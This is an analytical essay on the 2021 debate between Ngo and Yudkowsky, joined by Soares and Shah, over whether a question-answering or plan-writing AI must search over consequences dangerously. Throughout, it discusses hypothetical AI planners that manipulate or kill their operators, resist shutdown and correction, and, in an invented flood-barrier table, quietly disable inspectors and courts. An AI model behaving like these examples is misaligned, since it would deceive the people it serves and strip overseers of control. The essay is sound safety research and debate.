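# Must an Oracle AI Search over Consequences? Yudkowsky's Reply to Ngo on Question-Answering AI

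## The 2021 dialogue and what Ngo proposed

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The design attracts people who worry about very capable AI because it could separate understanding the world from wanting to change it, which always seem to go together in humans. If the separation works, people could take advice from a machine much smarter than they are without giving it control of anything.

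In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued to Richard Ngo that if a machine solves a problem no human can solve, and does it by a powerful search over consequences, the search may be dangerous no matter who acts on the result. Ngo thought that a machine could get a long way on understanding alone.

### The conversations

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. He was an early proponent of the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could end humanity. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduces Ngo as a former research engineer at DeepMind who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Ngo had already argued by email about whether an AI could have something like obedience as its goal.

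MIRI opened several Discord channels for arguments of this sort. The resulting series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, included participants from DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Ngo and Yudkowsky talked by text on 5 and 8 September, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. Ngo and Soares then wrote summaries in shared documents, and Yudkowsky annotated Ngo's, often to object. MIRI calls the logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw", and they include lunch breaks and a retracted message. The first log is dated 15 November 2021 on GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative front end to the forum LessWrong.

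Shortly before that, Yudkowsky added a preface to "Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty", the transcript that he and Ngo published. He asked people summarising him to write that he replied so-and-so, not that his main idea, key point or primary argument was such-and-such. He explained that everybody has a different sticking point and that his conversations change drastically to address it. The space he gives a topic is therefore poor evidence of how important he thinks it is. For example, consequentialism took up most of the second session, but he said that he had spent little time talking about it until people started arguing.

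Yudkowsky also corrected Ngo several times for reading "by default" as a stronger claim than he intended. His replies were about what people were likely to build first, with methods like those of 2021, in the short time he expected them to have. He did not think a safe question-answerer was impossible.

### Ngo's suggestion

Ngo began by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs, which means getting them to do what people intend, looked very difficult. But he thought people might not have to face the full problem, because at some point AIs would be doing most of the work. He proposed that an AI could make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would involve exceptionally dangerous work, such as writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. Ngo thought the work looked safer than that because it mostly involved solving intellectual problems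 rather than achieving outcomes in the world.

Yudkowsky answered that every AI output has outcomes in the world. Ngo then argued more precisely that a system trained mainly to make predictions would by default lack a lot of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals. He therefore thought it plausible that people could build AIs that were significantly more intelligent than humans, in the sense of understanding the world, but significantly less agentic. He acknowledged that "agentic" was vague, and in his summary of the session he defined agency, roughly, as having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes.

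Ngo brought up the oracle an hour later. He expected that people could fairly safely ask questions of a human-level intelligence that had not evolved mainly to do things resembling a bid for world domination, and that the same would be true of one noticeably above human level. He asked how far above human level a system could get at answering questions and understanding the world before it decided to take over. He didn't specify an architecture or list any questions, and he said he felt uncertain over a broad range of possibilities. Yudkowsky agreed in part. He thought an AGI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

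Ngo's evidence from machine learning was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text and released in 2020. It could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Ngo said he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had been unable to get reasoning out of language models without first training them to act in complex environments. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was an interaction among huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, and he suspected that more layers alone would not turn it into a true AGI. He described what Ngo called its lack of agency as a lack of deep problem-solving patterns.

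Ngo returned to this in a write-up of 25 September, arguing that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on one spectrum, because a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to understand them at a higher level. But he gave himself less credit for this view because he had the benefit of hindsight. Before the GPT models appeared, he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position.

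His other reason came from evolution. People's ancestors spent their days surviving rather than solving maths problems. Their children also did not inherit what the parents knew about the world and had to learn it again, which made humans good at unfamiliar tasks. Ngo called this a genomic bottleneck. Neural networks do not have this history. Yudkowsky agreed with both observations. Ngo inferred that people want power mainly because seeking it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over the tribe. He also inferred that, because evolution had done very little to fit brains for science, it should be significantly easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world.

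Yudkowsky accepted the second inference in a broad sense. But he said that until Ngo understood what the ability to do science and the ability to take over have in common, he would keep overestimating how far an AI could get with the first without the second. He compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones at all. Ngo pointed to a bias in the other direction, which is that people who do not know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky granted that as well. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate parts of the brain that serve them, would assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. Both warnings are sound, but they do not settle whether the two abilities can be separated. Knowledge of the mechanism would settle it, but Yudkowsky admitted that he had not had much luck explaining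 the mechanism to anyone.

Ngo also argued that many traits agents need, such as long-term memory and self-awareness, would mostly not arise in an oracle's training, because they bring no advantage to an AI that spends its training answering questions and has little contact with the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that an ability can extend beyond the training that produced it. He cited Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (word fragments) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a factor of ten, and said that a factor of a hundred would surprise him a little.

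In the September write-up, Ngo made this idea testable in principle. He claimed that if an AI had learned only to answer questions, and did so at human level, getting it to match people at real-world tasks without specific training would be much more like teaching chimpanzees science than like teaching adults to reason about a new subject. He thought chimpanzees have reasonably general intelligence, but that evolution directed it toward things other than science. Beth Barnes, another researcher who commented on the draft, did not find this intuitive. Predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her to have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science.

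Barnes's objection is good. A system that can say what would persuade a given committee already has most of what it needs to persuade them, and nothing chimpanzees do is as close to chemistry as that. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position claimed too much for her point to support it.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears in the transcript. Ngo told Filan in March 2022 that he accepted the idea that there is something fundamentally dangerous about intelligence, and that at the highest levels of general intelligence it becomes very hard to stop an AI from using its abilities against people. He doubted that this tells us much about systems only somewhat better than humans at research, which were the systems he wanted to use.

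### What the answers would be for

Yudkowsky kept asking what anyone would do with an intelligence weakened in this way. He said he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world.

Yudkowsky's question assumes that once AGI exists, only a few groups will have it for, at best, three months to two years. After that too many will have it, and one of them will increase its power until it destroys the world. One of the first few groups therefore has to do something that prevents this, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. As far as he could tell, humans could not perform such an act unaided, or they could do it now, so the AI has to supply the missing ability. His stock example is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that melts every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He added that he does not plan to do this and uses it only to convey how much power a pivotal act would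 take. He would have been extremely interested in a pivotal act made up entirely of machine-checkable proofs, but he knew of none.

Ngo needs an oracle's answers to become useful enough at a lower level of ability than the one at which the machinery behind them becomes dangerous. In his own summary, AGIs will probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower tasks such as alignment research, before they are strongly superhuman at seeking power. The pivotal-act assumption raises the level of ability an oracle needs to be useful enough, perhaps past the level at which it becomes dangerous. Someone who rejects that assumption can agree with everything Yudkowsky says about search and still want a modest oracle, because help with medicine or everyday safety research is worth having even if it does not save the world.

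Ngo remarked that the framing "builds in doom by default" and agreed to work within the assumption only "for current purposes". When Yudkowsky asked about uses, Ngo named alignment research. He also said he expected the first systems of roughly this intelligence to create great wealth and useful science, in a world that took AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky doubted there would be time, and expected the phase of roughly human-level AGI to last less than five years.

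On 8 September Ngo brought up two other candidates. One was to monitor AI projects well enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. The other was to produce arguments or demonstrations that would scare world leaders into holding progress back. Yudkowsky replied that adequate monitoring was not politically feasible and gave the AI little to do, and that arguments that compelling amounted to superhuman manipulation. They then moved on from geopolitics.

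Ngo also told Filan that "pivotal action" was a bit of a misnomer. He imagined the world dealing with the problem as people recognized its scale, using measures similar to the monitoring of uranium enrichment. He still hoped that AIs would help with safety research, but he could not point to a particular proposal and say that it would work, so he only partly answered Yudkowsky's question about uses.

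### Oracles, agents and three kinds of search

Ngo's write-up at first referred to "oracle AGIs", and Yudkowsky asked what the term meant. He assumed that Ngo did not just mean an AI that produces plans and leaves others to carry them out, since a switch that routed its output to a motor would make it an agent. Ngo deleted the word "oracle" and wrote instead of an AI trained only to answer questions. Yudkowsky said that his reply applied equally to such an AI, and asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world.

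"Oracle" describes a machine's output, which consists only of answers. An agent chooses and carries out actions to bring about a result. "Consequentialist", in Yudkowsky's sense, describes how something selects its outputs, which is by what they lead to. This differs from the moral theory of the same name, which concerns what makes an act right. Yudkowsky's example was a cat hunting a mouse. If the mouse moves, the cat moves its legs differently and still catches it.

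So an oracle can be a consequentialist, and if it chooses its answers for their effects, answering is a way of acting. Ngo used "consequentialist" more narrowly. For him, a system could reason about consequences without being a consequentialist, as long as it did not use that reasoning to choose actions that achieve its own goals.

"Search over consequences" is also a loose phrase, and can refer to at least three activities. This division is this report's own, not Ngo's or Yudkowsky's.

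Searching over plans means picking, from many possible courses of action, one that is predicted to lead to a given result. Someone who has to be at a wedding by noon does this when they compare trains and connections. A friend can do the search for them without making the trip.

Search over replies means picking what to say by the effect it will have on the reader or the world. A shop assistant does this when they have learned which compliments sell coats and give each customer the one most likely to work, almost regardless of whether the coat fits.

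Searching over reasoning steps means trying lines of thought until one solves the problem. Someone doing a crossword, for example, tries a word, sees that it clashes with a letter already in the grid, and tries another. Solving the puzzle doesn't require changing anything outside the grid.

As Yudkowsky remarks, every AI output has outcomes in the world, including an oracle's, but this does not show that the oracle searches over replies. A thermometer's reading affects what people wear, but the thermometer does not select the reading for that effect. In these terms, Ngo hopes for an oracle that searches hard over reasoning steps, perhaps over plans when someone asks for one, and hardly at all over replies. Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars gives a reason to doubt that these three kinds of search would stay separate. A system that is very good at finding the step that completes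 a proof, or the connection that gets the traveller to the wedding, may need little change to find the sentence that gets a reader to comply. The change needed seems smallest for a machine that writes plans for people to carry out, because its job is already to search over plans.

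## An AI that writes plans for people to carry out

Suppose an AI makes much better plans than any person, but only writes them down for people to read. Ngo put this case to Yudkowsky in their second session, on 8 September 2021. The case is hard for Ngo because this AI plainly searches over plans, and he had to show that it could do so without also searching over replies. Yudkowsky thought this distinction would provide much less safety than Ngo hoped.

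### The outcome pump

Ngo and Yudkowsky had already disagreed that day about what counts as a search. Ngo pointed out that someone writing a poem line by line may think only a few words ahead, yet the whole poem comes out highly polished. Yudkowsky replied that planning is only one way to succeed at a search, and that a strong enough search is dangerous however it works. He used to tell people to imagine a paperclip-making AI as a broken, mindless time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips.

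Ngo recognised this as the outcome pump from Yudkowsky's older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The pump is a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Its user can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If an outcome has initial probability *p* and reset probability *r*, its final probability is proportional to *p* × (1 − *r*). In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin flip has a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, so the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

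In the essay, a woman is trapped in a burning building. Her child, outside in a wheelchair, sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has a button for users who regret their wish, and by default a future in which someone presses it is almost certain to reset, but a burning beam flattens the child first. If the child rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the machine shares all the values behind the wish.

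The pump defeats its own safety button even though nothing in this story is hostile. Yudkowsky made the same point to Ngo about paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and anything that selects hard enough for paperclips will find it.

A lot depends on how strongly the pump selects, though. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that firefighters rescue the mother in one future out of a hundred and an explosion throws her clear in one out of a million. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the user's settings favour it over a rescue by more than 10,000 to 1. A pump that just reset until she was outside would produce 10,000 rescues for every explosion. The story illustrates well what extreme selection does with a badly chosen target, but it is weaker evidence about machines that select more gently.

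### Writing the plan down

Ngo then supposed that training had produced an "epistemic subsystem", concerned with knowing things rather than doing them, and that it could make much better plans than any human. Yudkowsky was confused by the word "epistemic" and asked why it applied to a system that searches paths through time and outputs the ones that score highly. Ngo answered that the system doesn't carry out the plans.

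Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system uses to select the plans that people see, and why passing its output through people helps. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it could send the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory, or people could read them and retype them into an email. He saw no obvious difference in safety. He is right about retyping, because someone who copies a sequence they can't understand isn't checking it, but his example doesn't cover someone who understands the plan and refuses to carry it out.

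Ngo replied that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects, does not seem to choose what to recognise by what will follow from recognising it. He asked why a planning system couldn't likewise output plans without choosing them by the consequences of outputting them. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo guessed that it would be about feedback, since a system trained on people's ratings of its plans may learn to write plans that get good ratings instead of good plans, which would be a search over replies.

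Yudkowsky said that even if someone avoided this problem, the system would still output plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He compared asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist to asking for "nonwet water". He said the system is consequentialist because of the work it does, and that a time machine with no thoughts could do the same work.

Yudkowsky is right that anyone who wants a plan that works has to select it for its consequences. But the same is true of a soup recipe, so we can't identify dangerous plans by whether they are consequentialist in this sense.

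### Ngo's planner for situations that aren't real

Ngo illustrated his narrower sense of "consequentialist" by imagining a planner that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. Someone then gives it a situation that nobody is in. The plan would achieve the goal if someone in that situation followed it, but the planner is not trying to achieve anything in its actual situation.

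Yudkowsky conceded more here than anywhere else in the exchange. He agreed that such a hypothetical planner is a coherent thing to try to build and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training would produce it. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet it did not produce humans who care explicitly about doing so. Similarly, training on imaginary situations might not produce a system that cares only about imaginary situations. He added that a plan that would kill its operators or corrupt their minds in the imagined situation might do the same to the people running the system in the real one.

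He also pointed out that anyone can give the planner the real world as its hypothetical situation, which makes it the dangerous consequentialist Ngo wanted to avoid without changing anything inside it. Soares raised an objection he expected from readers, that the planner still only describes plans that would work, whereas an agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this is a difference, but said that the planner is one line of code away from being "a Big Scary Thing" and so is likely to be scary in many other ways too.

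The thought experiment shows that the danger needs no inner drive or wish for power, but the step from "one line of code away" to "scary in many other ways" is less convincing. Someone who applies Ngo's planner to the real world also gives it a goal, and if the planner works as he described, it will plan for that goal rather than one of its own. The goal may be foolish or badly worded, as with the outcome pump, but that is a different problem from a planner that works against its users.

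### Short plans and the other 1%

Ngo next suggested training the system so that only the broad outline of a plan gets through. He pictured a plan as having one component that helps whoever carries it out and another that works against them. He thought one might be much larger than the other, though he did not think that anyone could separate the two or that they differed in kind. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep only the good one.

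Yudkowsky then wrote a one-line program that prints an instruction to Richard Ngo to go and save the world. The program outputs a short, high-level plan and is perfectly safe. In Yudkowsky's view, the danger comes from how hard the system has to work to find the plan. He asked why, if people could follow a high-level plan that saves the world, nobody had thought of it already. He argued that either finding it takes a deep understanding of many complicated things, in which case a system that steers slightly wrong is very dangerous, or the plan is too weak to save the world. Ngo said that he had no particular plan in mind and was only trying to understand consequentialism more clearly.

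Ngo accepted that at the limit of ability people can say little about how a machine does its work and have to reason from the work itself. But he was asking about systems below that limit that can still plan and do research beyond what humanity can manage. He wondered whether training could tilt them toward spending 99% of their time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He compared this to the rough division in humans between moving around and thinking, which evolution produced without making the two fundamentally different.

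Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. To be safe, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finishes the thought. Ngo later summarised him as saying that no training regime could get a system to spend 99% of its time on the design. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the regimes that people come up with first.

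A share of time is a poor measure of safety, since someone who spends 1% of the year burgling houses is still a burglar. But whether 1% is lethal depends on what the system can do in that time. An office worker who spent 1% of an eight-hour day, about five minutes, plotting against everyone else would probably not get far. Yudkowsky chose a designer of nanomachines as his example because he thought nothing much weaker would be worth having. For a planner that is only somewhat better than people, his reply gives a reason to worry but does not settle whether 1% would be lethal.

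### Three plans for a flood barrier

The following example and its numbers are invented. A city wants a flood barrier, and a planner has found three ways to get one built. Plan C succeeds so often because it also disables the people who could stop it, such as the inspectors and the courts. The city council approves each plan from a summary, and plan C's summary leaves this out.

| Plan | Chance of success if followed | Chance of approval | Chance of both |
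|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |

A planner picks C whether it selects by success, by approval, or by the product of the two. Inspectors sometimes stop projects, so a plan that gets rid of them succeeds more often, and the planner needs no ill will towards the council to choose it. The planner may have spent less than 1% of its time on how to manipulate the council, because disabling the inspectors was part of solving its problem. The summary may leave out the disabling of the inspectors only because summaries are short, which is a problem for Ngo's suggestion that short plans are safer.

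An honest summary would help. If it cut the chance that the council approves plan C to 0.05, a planner that selects by the chance of approval would pick A, and one that selects by the chance of both approval and success would pick B. A planner that selects by the chance of success alone would still pick C, and the council would have to reject it.

An oracle that only forecasts how A and B would turn out never produces C. It reports 0.40 and 0.70, and the council can choose B, much better informed. Designs that only report probabilities try to keep this advantage. But someone or something has to think of A and B. If people do, the oracle can only help them choose among plans that people can invent. If a machine does, that machine is doing the search over plans.

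The example shows that strong selection can pick a plan like C, not that it will, because C is in the table by design. If the best plan had been a better way to pour concrete, the same selection would have picked that.

### Why a plan that works might resist its owners

Soares gave a reason to expect plans like C in his 12 September notes, which are included in Ngo and Yudkowsky's transcript. He imagined a plan for founding a Silicon Valley startup that works virtually every time, whoever follows it. The plan would need ways to deal with whatever goes wrong, which might include superhumanly good methods for analysing competitors' psychology and putting pressure on their weak points. Soares argued that such a plan is scary no matter who or what wrote it, because it corrects course towards a target that could be anything.

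Yudkowsky did not think it would help much for people and an AI to revise the plan together as they went along, because a joint process that reliably reaches a narrow target must also be correcting for obstacles. A plan from GPT-3 would be full of impossible actions and steps that undo one another, so it would be safe but useless.

Soares compared a good plan to a laser that has to refocus in fog and get around mirrors. In this analogy, shutting an AI down is like adding fog, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror, so people want a beam that corrects for all interference except their own. Yudkowsky liked the analogy and added that a roomful of people had once spent several days at a workshop trying to design a system that would let people shut it down without steering them into doing so, and that every design had failed.

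This is the best argument on Yudkowsky's side for why a good plan might involve treating its owners as an obstacle. But it depends on selecting plans almost entirely for success. The city could insist on a plan that stops whenever the council votes to stop, and accept a lower chance that the barrier gets built. In the table, choosing B over C lowers that chance by 25 percentage points. Ngo favoured something like this, a system whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties that are not just about outcomes. Yudkowsky thought such systems would be hard to build.

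### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, drafted a summary of the debate that November and sent it to both men to check. A revised version came out in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). The draft and the long argument that followed are in a later transcript, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*.

Shah was in "violent agreement" with Yudkowsky that plans with a high impact need consequentialist reasoning, and that people will build AIs that produce them. But he objected that if a system only states its plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to realise where it leads. This raises the level of intelligence at which disaster happens. Shah thought there was a real chance that measures like this would be enough to prevent disaster up to the level of AI needed for a pivotal act.

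Yudkowsky replied that having people carry out the plans would not make the AI significantly safer if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world. An AI that wrote weaker plans would be very safe but too weak to do that. He again used the example of nanotechnology, where a plan might consist of megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no human could check what they were all for. He accused optimists of picturing an AI that hands over recipes for nanotechnology when they are asked how powerful it is, then switching to one that gives a mathematician a hint when they are asked how safe it is.

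Shah suggested that AIs could help with the checking. Two copies of a system would each defend an answer, and a human would judge the debate on the reasoning. Yudkowsky asked what the judges would do if each AI said the other's plan was murderous. Shah expected that a good plan would come with some large tree of arguments that people could follow. Yudkowsky said he flatly disbelieved the whole scheme.

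Shah's objection holds up well for plans that people can understand, because reading a plan gives some protection. Yudkowsky's example shows only that this protection fails for plans like the one with the atoms. Whether reading gives enough protection depends on how much the plan has to achieve, which is the pivotal-act assumption again. Ngo raised another limit. Shah's draft attributed to him the claim that people would carry out plans to save the world but not plans to destroy it. Ngo did not endorse this, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world.

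### From strong selection to selection against people

Shah also asked whether he or Yudkowsky, with enough extra intelligence, could write a plan to help an alien civilisation improve its world while remaining open to the aliens' corrections. Soares said he would be able to but wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky answered similarly about the Babyeaters, an imaginary species that eats its young. He said he could help them on their own terms if someone paid him enough, but otherwise he wouldn't want to.

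Shah concluded that the plan is dangerous only if the planner has bad motives. He had first understood Yudkowsky to mean that any workable plan for building nanomachines is dangerous no matter who writes it, which he thought was obviously false if the writer means well. He now understood Yudkowsky to mean that reading the plan adds no safety, because a superintelligence that doesn't share its readers' goals would choose a plan that convinces them and still kills them.

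Even if a strong plan needs strong selection, that selection works against the people who asked for the plan only if its target differs from what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to differ by default, because training rewards skill at planning, whatever the plans are for. Shah disagreed, and thought there was a real chance that the target would be good enough to avoid catastrophe without much work on alignment.

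Getting around people also has to help with reaching that target, and there is less disagreement about this. Shah thought it straightforwardly true that a misaligned superintelligence would find ways to manipulate people. Ngo accepted something similar for the most capable systems, but expected the first ones above human level to depart from the ideal consequentialist in all sorts of ways, as humans do, and hoped training could determine some of those ways. Finally, the people who carry out the plan have to miss the problem until it is too late. Yudkowsky, unlike Shah, expects them to miss it in any plan strong enough to matter.

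Shah was most confused by how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were. He could agree that guaranteeing safety would require solving every problem they raised, but not that everyone would almost certainly die otherwise. Yudkowsky answered that every rocket tends to explode unless its engineers constrain every part of it, and that people who work with powerful forces get more bad surprises than good ones. This is a sound reason to test a planner very carefully, but a weaker reason to be sure of disaster, because it assumes that small errors in the target lead to disaster, which Shah doubted. The outcome pump suggests that such errors do lead to disaster when selection is extreme, but often don't when it is mild.

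Soares told Shah that having an AI output plans without executing them does very little for safety, though "not nothing". But he granted that if someone had a powerful optimiser that only produced plans for a given goal, and those plans left people able to correct it, the problem would be mostly solved. He thought the hard part was getting a powerful optimiser to aim at that.

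## An AI that proves theorems or does science

Nobody has to carry out a proof, and a computer can check every step, so proofs hardly pose the danger that Soares saw in plans. If Ngo's hope holds for any AI, it should hold for one that searches hard over reasoning steps and does nothing else. Yudkowsky argued against this hope because he thought that training methods able to produce great skill at one hard task would tend to produce general machinery that would be good for other tasks too.

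### Red cars and blue cars

Developers mostly train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge number of settings a little at a time so that the network does better on its training tasks. They don't choose the internal mechanisms this produces. A network trained to drive red cars learns to steer, brake and judge distance, and these skills work on blue cars too. Yudkowsky thought a developer might manage to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to, but not one that is superb with red cars and unable to drive blue ones just because it never practised on them.

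He applied this to mathematics. People prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they once needed for chipping handaxes and dealing with each other, so he found it plausible that skill at proofs would carry over to making handaxes and manipulating people. He also pointed out that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". He recalled that the economist Robin Hanson, in an old debate with him, had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 then generalised more widely, from a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued AI would.

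The comparison assumes the point in dispute. A car's paint makes no difference to driving it, but Ngo was asking whether proving theorems is that close to manipulating people. The evidence from humans also shows transfer in only one direction. Evolution trained people on tools and neighbours, and mathematical ability came as a by-product. Ngo needed to know whether training on mathematics would produce skill with people, and skill may transfer less well in that direction.

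### The theorem prover Yudkowsky allowed

Ngo imagined one system setting theorems and another learning to prove them. He expected the prover to become far better than any human without having goals about the real world.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He imagined aliens promising to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers where *a* + *b* = *c*. In that case, he said, one plausible way to save the world would be to build "a shallow mind" that learned a great many fairly shallow proof patterns through self-play. Its wide memory and deep search would make up for understanding mathematics less deeply than people do. He was not sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

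Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove theorems slightly beyond human reach without being much of an agent. But Ngo was thinking of a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, and perhaps understands nothing else, or only some other sciences. He wanted to use it to help solve alignment, and Yudkowsky denied that a shallow proof of the ABC Conjecture has much in common with that task.

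### What science adds

Science looks more dangerous than proving theorems because people have to judge the answers, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments.

A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, regardless of how persuasive they are. When people are the judges, training rewards whatever convinces them. An AI that explains why a drug works could score as well with a false explanation that flatters the judges' own theories as with a true one. This could lead the AI to search over replies for convincing ones, even if its developers wanted only explanations.

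Hypotheses are a problem because forming them requires a model of some part of the world, while a theorem prover can work from axioms and rules. This matters more when that part of the world involves people. A model of galaxies can leave out the people who pay for telescopes, but a model of elections has to include people.

Planning experiments means searching over plans. Samples spoil and equipment breaks, and a good experimenter works around such obstacles, which is the same behavior that worried Soares. But planning experiments is also the easiest part to leave to people, who could design and run their own tests of the AI's hypotheses, though more slowly. They could also rely less on human judges by scoring the AI's forecasts against measurements. They would still need the AI to come up with hypotheses about the world, because that is what they want it for.

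Experiments also affect how developers would train such a system. In his September 2021 write-up, Ngo listed three kinds of training that he expected to contribute to AGI: learning from text, code and video; reinforcement learning (training by reward) on bounded tasks; and open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to the third kind, but thought that disaster from it was far off because real-world feedback is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments, since posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. He agreed, on one reading, that bounded tasks were safer, but he attributed this entirely to the bounds rather than to the human feedback that Ngo expected to go with them.

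Proving a given theorem is about as bounded as a task can be, while a year of laboratory work towards a cure is much closer to the open-ended training that worried Ngo.

### Chimpanzees and the path to general intelligence

Ngo's main reply to the red cars was his comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that an AI trained only to answer questions would find acting in the world about as hard as chimpanzees find science. He supported this with an explanation of human evolution. Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains, and humans evolved quickly from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, so he doubted that humans had acquired a new kind of thinking. He attributed the gap between the two species to humans' bigger brains, rich culture, and a range of small adaptations that make infants attend to language and copy other people.

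Ngo drew two odd predictions from this. The first was that chimpanzees with the human adaptations for learning from others, raised in a culture as rich as ours, could hold down jobs, mainly as manual labourers. The second was that a species with no more general intelligence than a chimpanzee, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, would do science better than humans. He admitted the second was "a pretty weird thought experiment".

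Barnes's concern that predicting the world and influencing it have too much in common applies more to science than to mathematics, since a theorem prover does not need to predict what people will do. Another problem is that AIs, unlike chimpanzees, train in a human culture from the beginning, as Ngo himself noted. A model trained on the internet has read about salesmanship, blackmail and office politics, whereas chimpanzees have had no similar exposure to science. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore fits an AI trained only on formal proofs much better than it fits a language model.

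Ngo also replied that the path from memorising patterns to general intelligence is continuous. Yudkowsky accepted his reasoning about patterns but didn't think it followed that systems built exactly like GPT-3 could keep going until they matched human depth. Even a continuous path can have steep stretches. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the draft, pointed out that lowering the error rate at each step of a long chain of reasoning could have outsized effects on programming, strategy and persuasion. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9% it completes the chain about 90% of the time, even if the way it thinks hasn't changed.

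Researchers can now look for some of the machinery directly. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a small version of Claude, the company's AI model, as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". So the model had picked an ending for the line and then written towards it.

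This gives Yudkowsky some support, because training a model to predict the next word produced planning that nobody had designed. But the model planned only on a very small scale, to make a rhyme. Strong performance also does not always need a visible search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 270-million-parameter network to play fast chess at grandmaster level without searching through moves as it played, although it had learned from the evaluations of a conventional chess program that does search.

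### What would the theory predict?

In their third conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how far to trust an abstract theory of this kind. Ngo claimed that Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too much on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the improvements to make more. Developers had since given AI powerful abilities simply by training larger networks on more hardware. Ngo suggested that consequentialism might likewise be a sound idea about very advanced AI but less useful than Yudkowsky thought for understanding the systems that come first.

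Yudkowsky answered that his old argument had not failed, because it was about how AI would improve once it was far enough along, not how it would reach human level. He had just missed that something more boring could happen earlier. Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it rests on the unstated premise that nothing else will get in the way. Yudkowsky accepted this. He used "miracle" to mean a pleasant surprise that his model did not lead him to expect, and he put the chance of being saved by one at under 10%, largely because people were so unprepared to take advantage of it.

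Ngo also thought that a theory held this confidently should make predictions in advance. He asked whether the successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility theory, the mathematical account of consistent choice behind Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism. Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because creatures that evolution had trained to run around had reached the Moon.

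Apollo illustrates well how far abilities can generalise, but Yudkowsky was explaining it decades later, so it isn't the advance prediction that Ngo wanted. In his comments on the September write-up, Yudkowsky gave a reason for not going into more detail. He said he would not win debates by correctly listing what GPT-like systems lacked, because the list would help people build AGI. This may be a good reason to keep quiet, but it gives others less reason to share his confidence.

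### From chess to the galaxy

A 2022 forum exchange made it easier to see where predictions might differ. A post had argued that, of all possible plans for curing cancer, most of those likeliest to work would involve acquiring resources and behaving as a consequentialist. Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout with a series of tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer itself, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving alignment, and taking over the galaxy.

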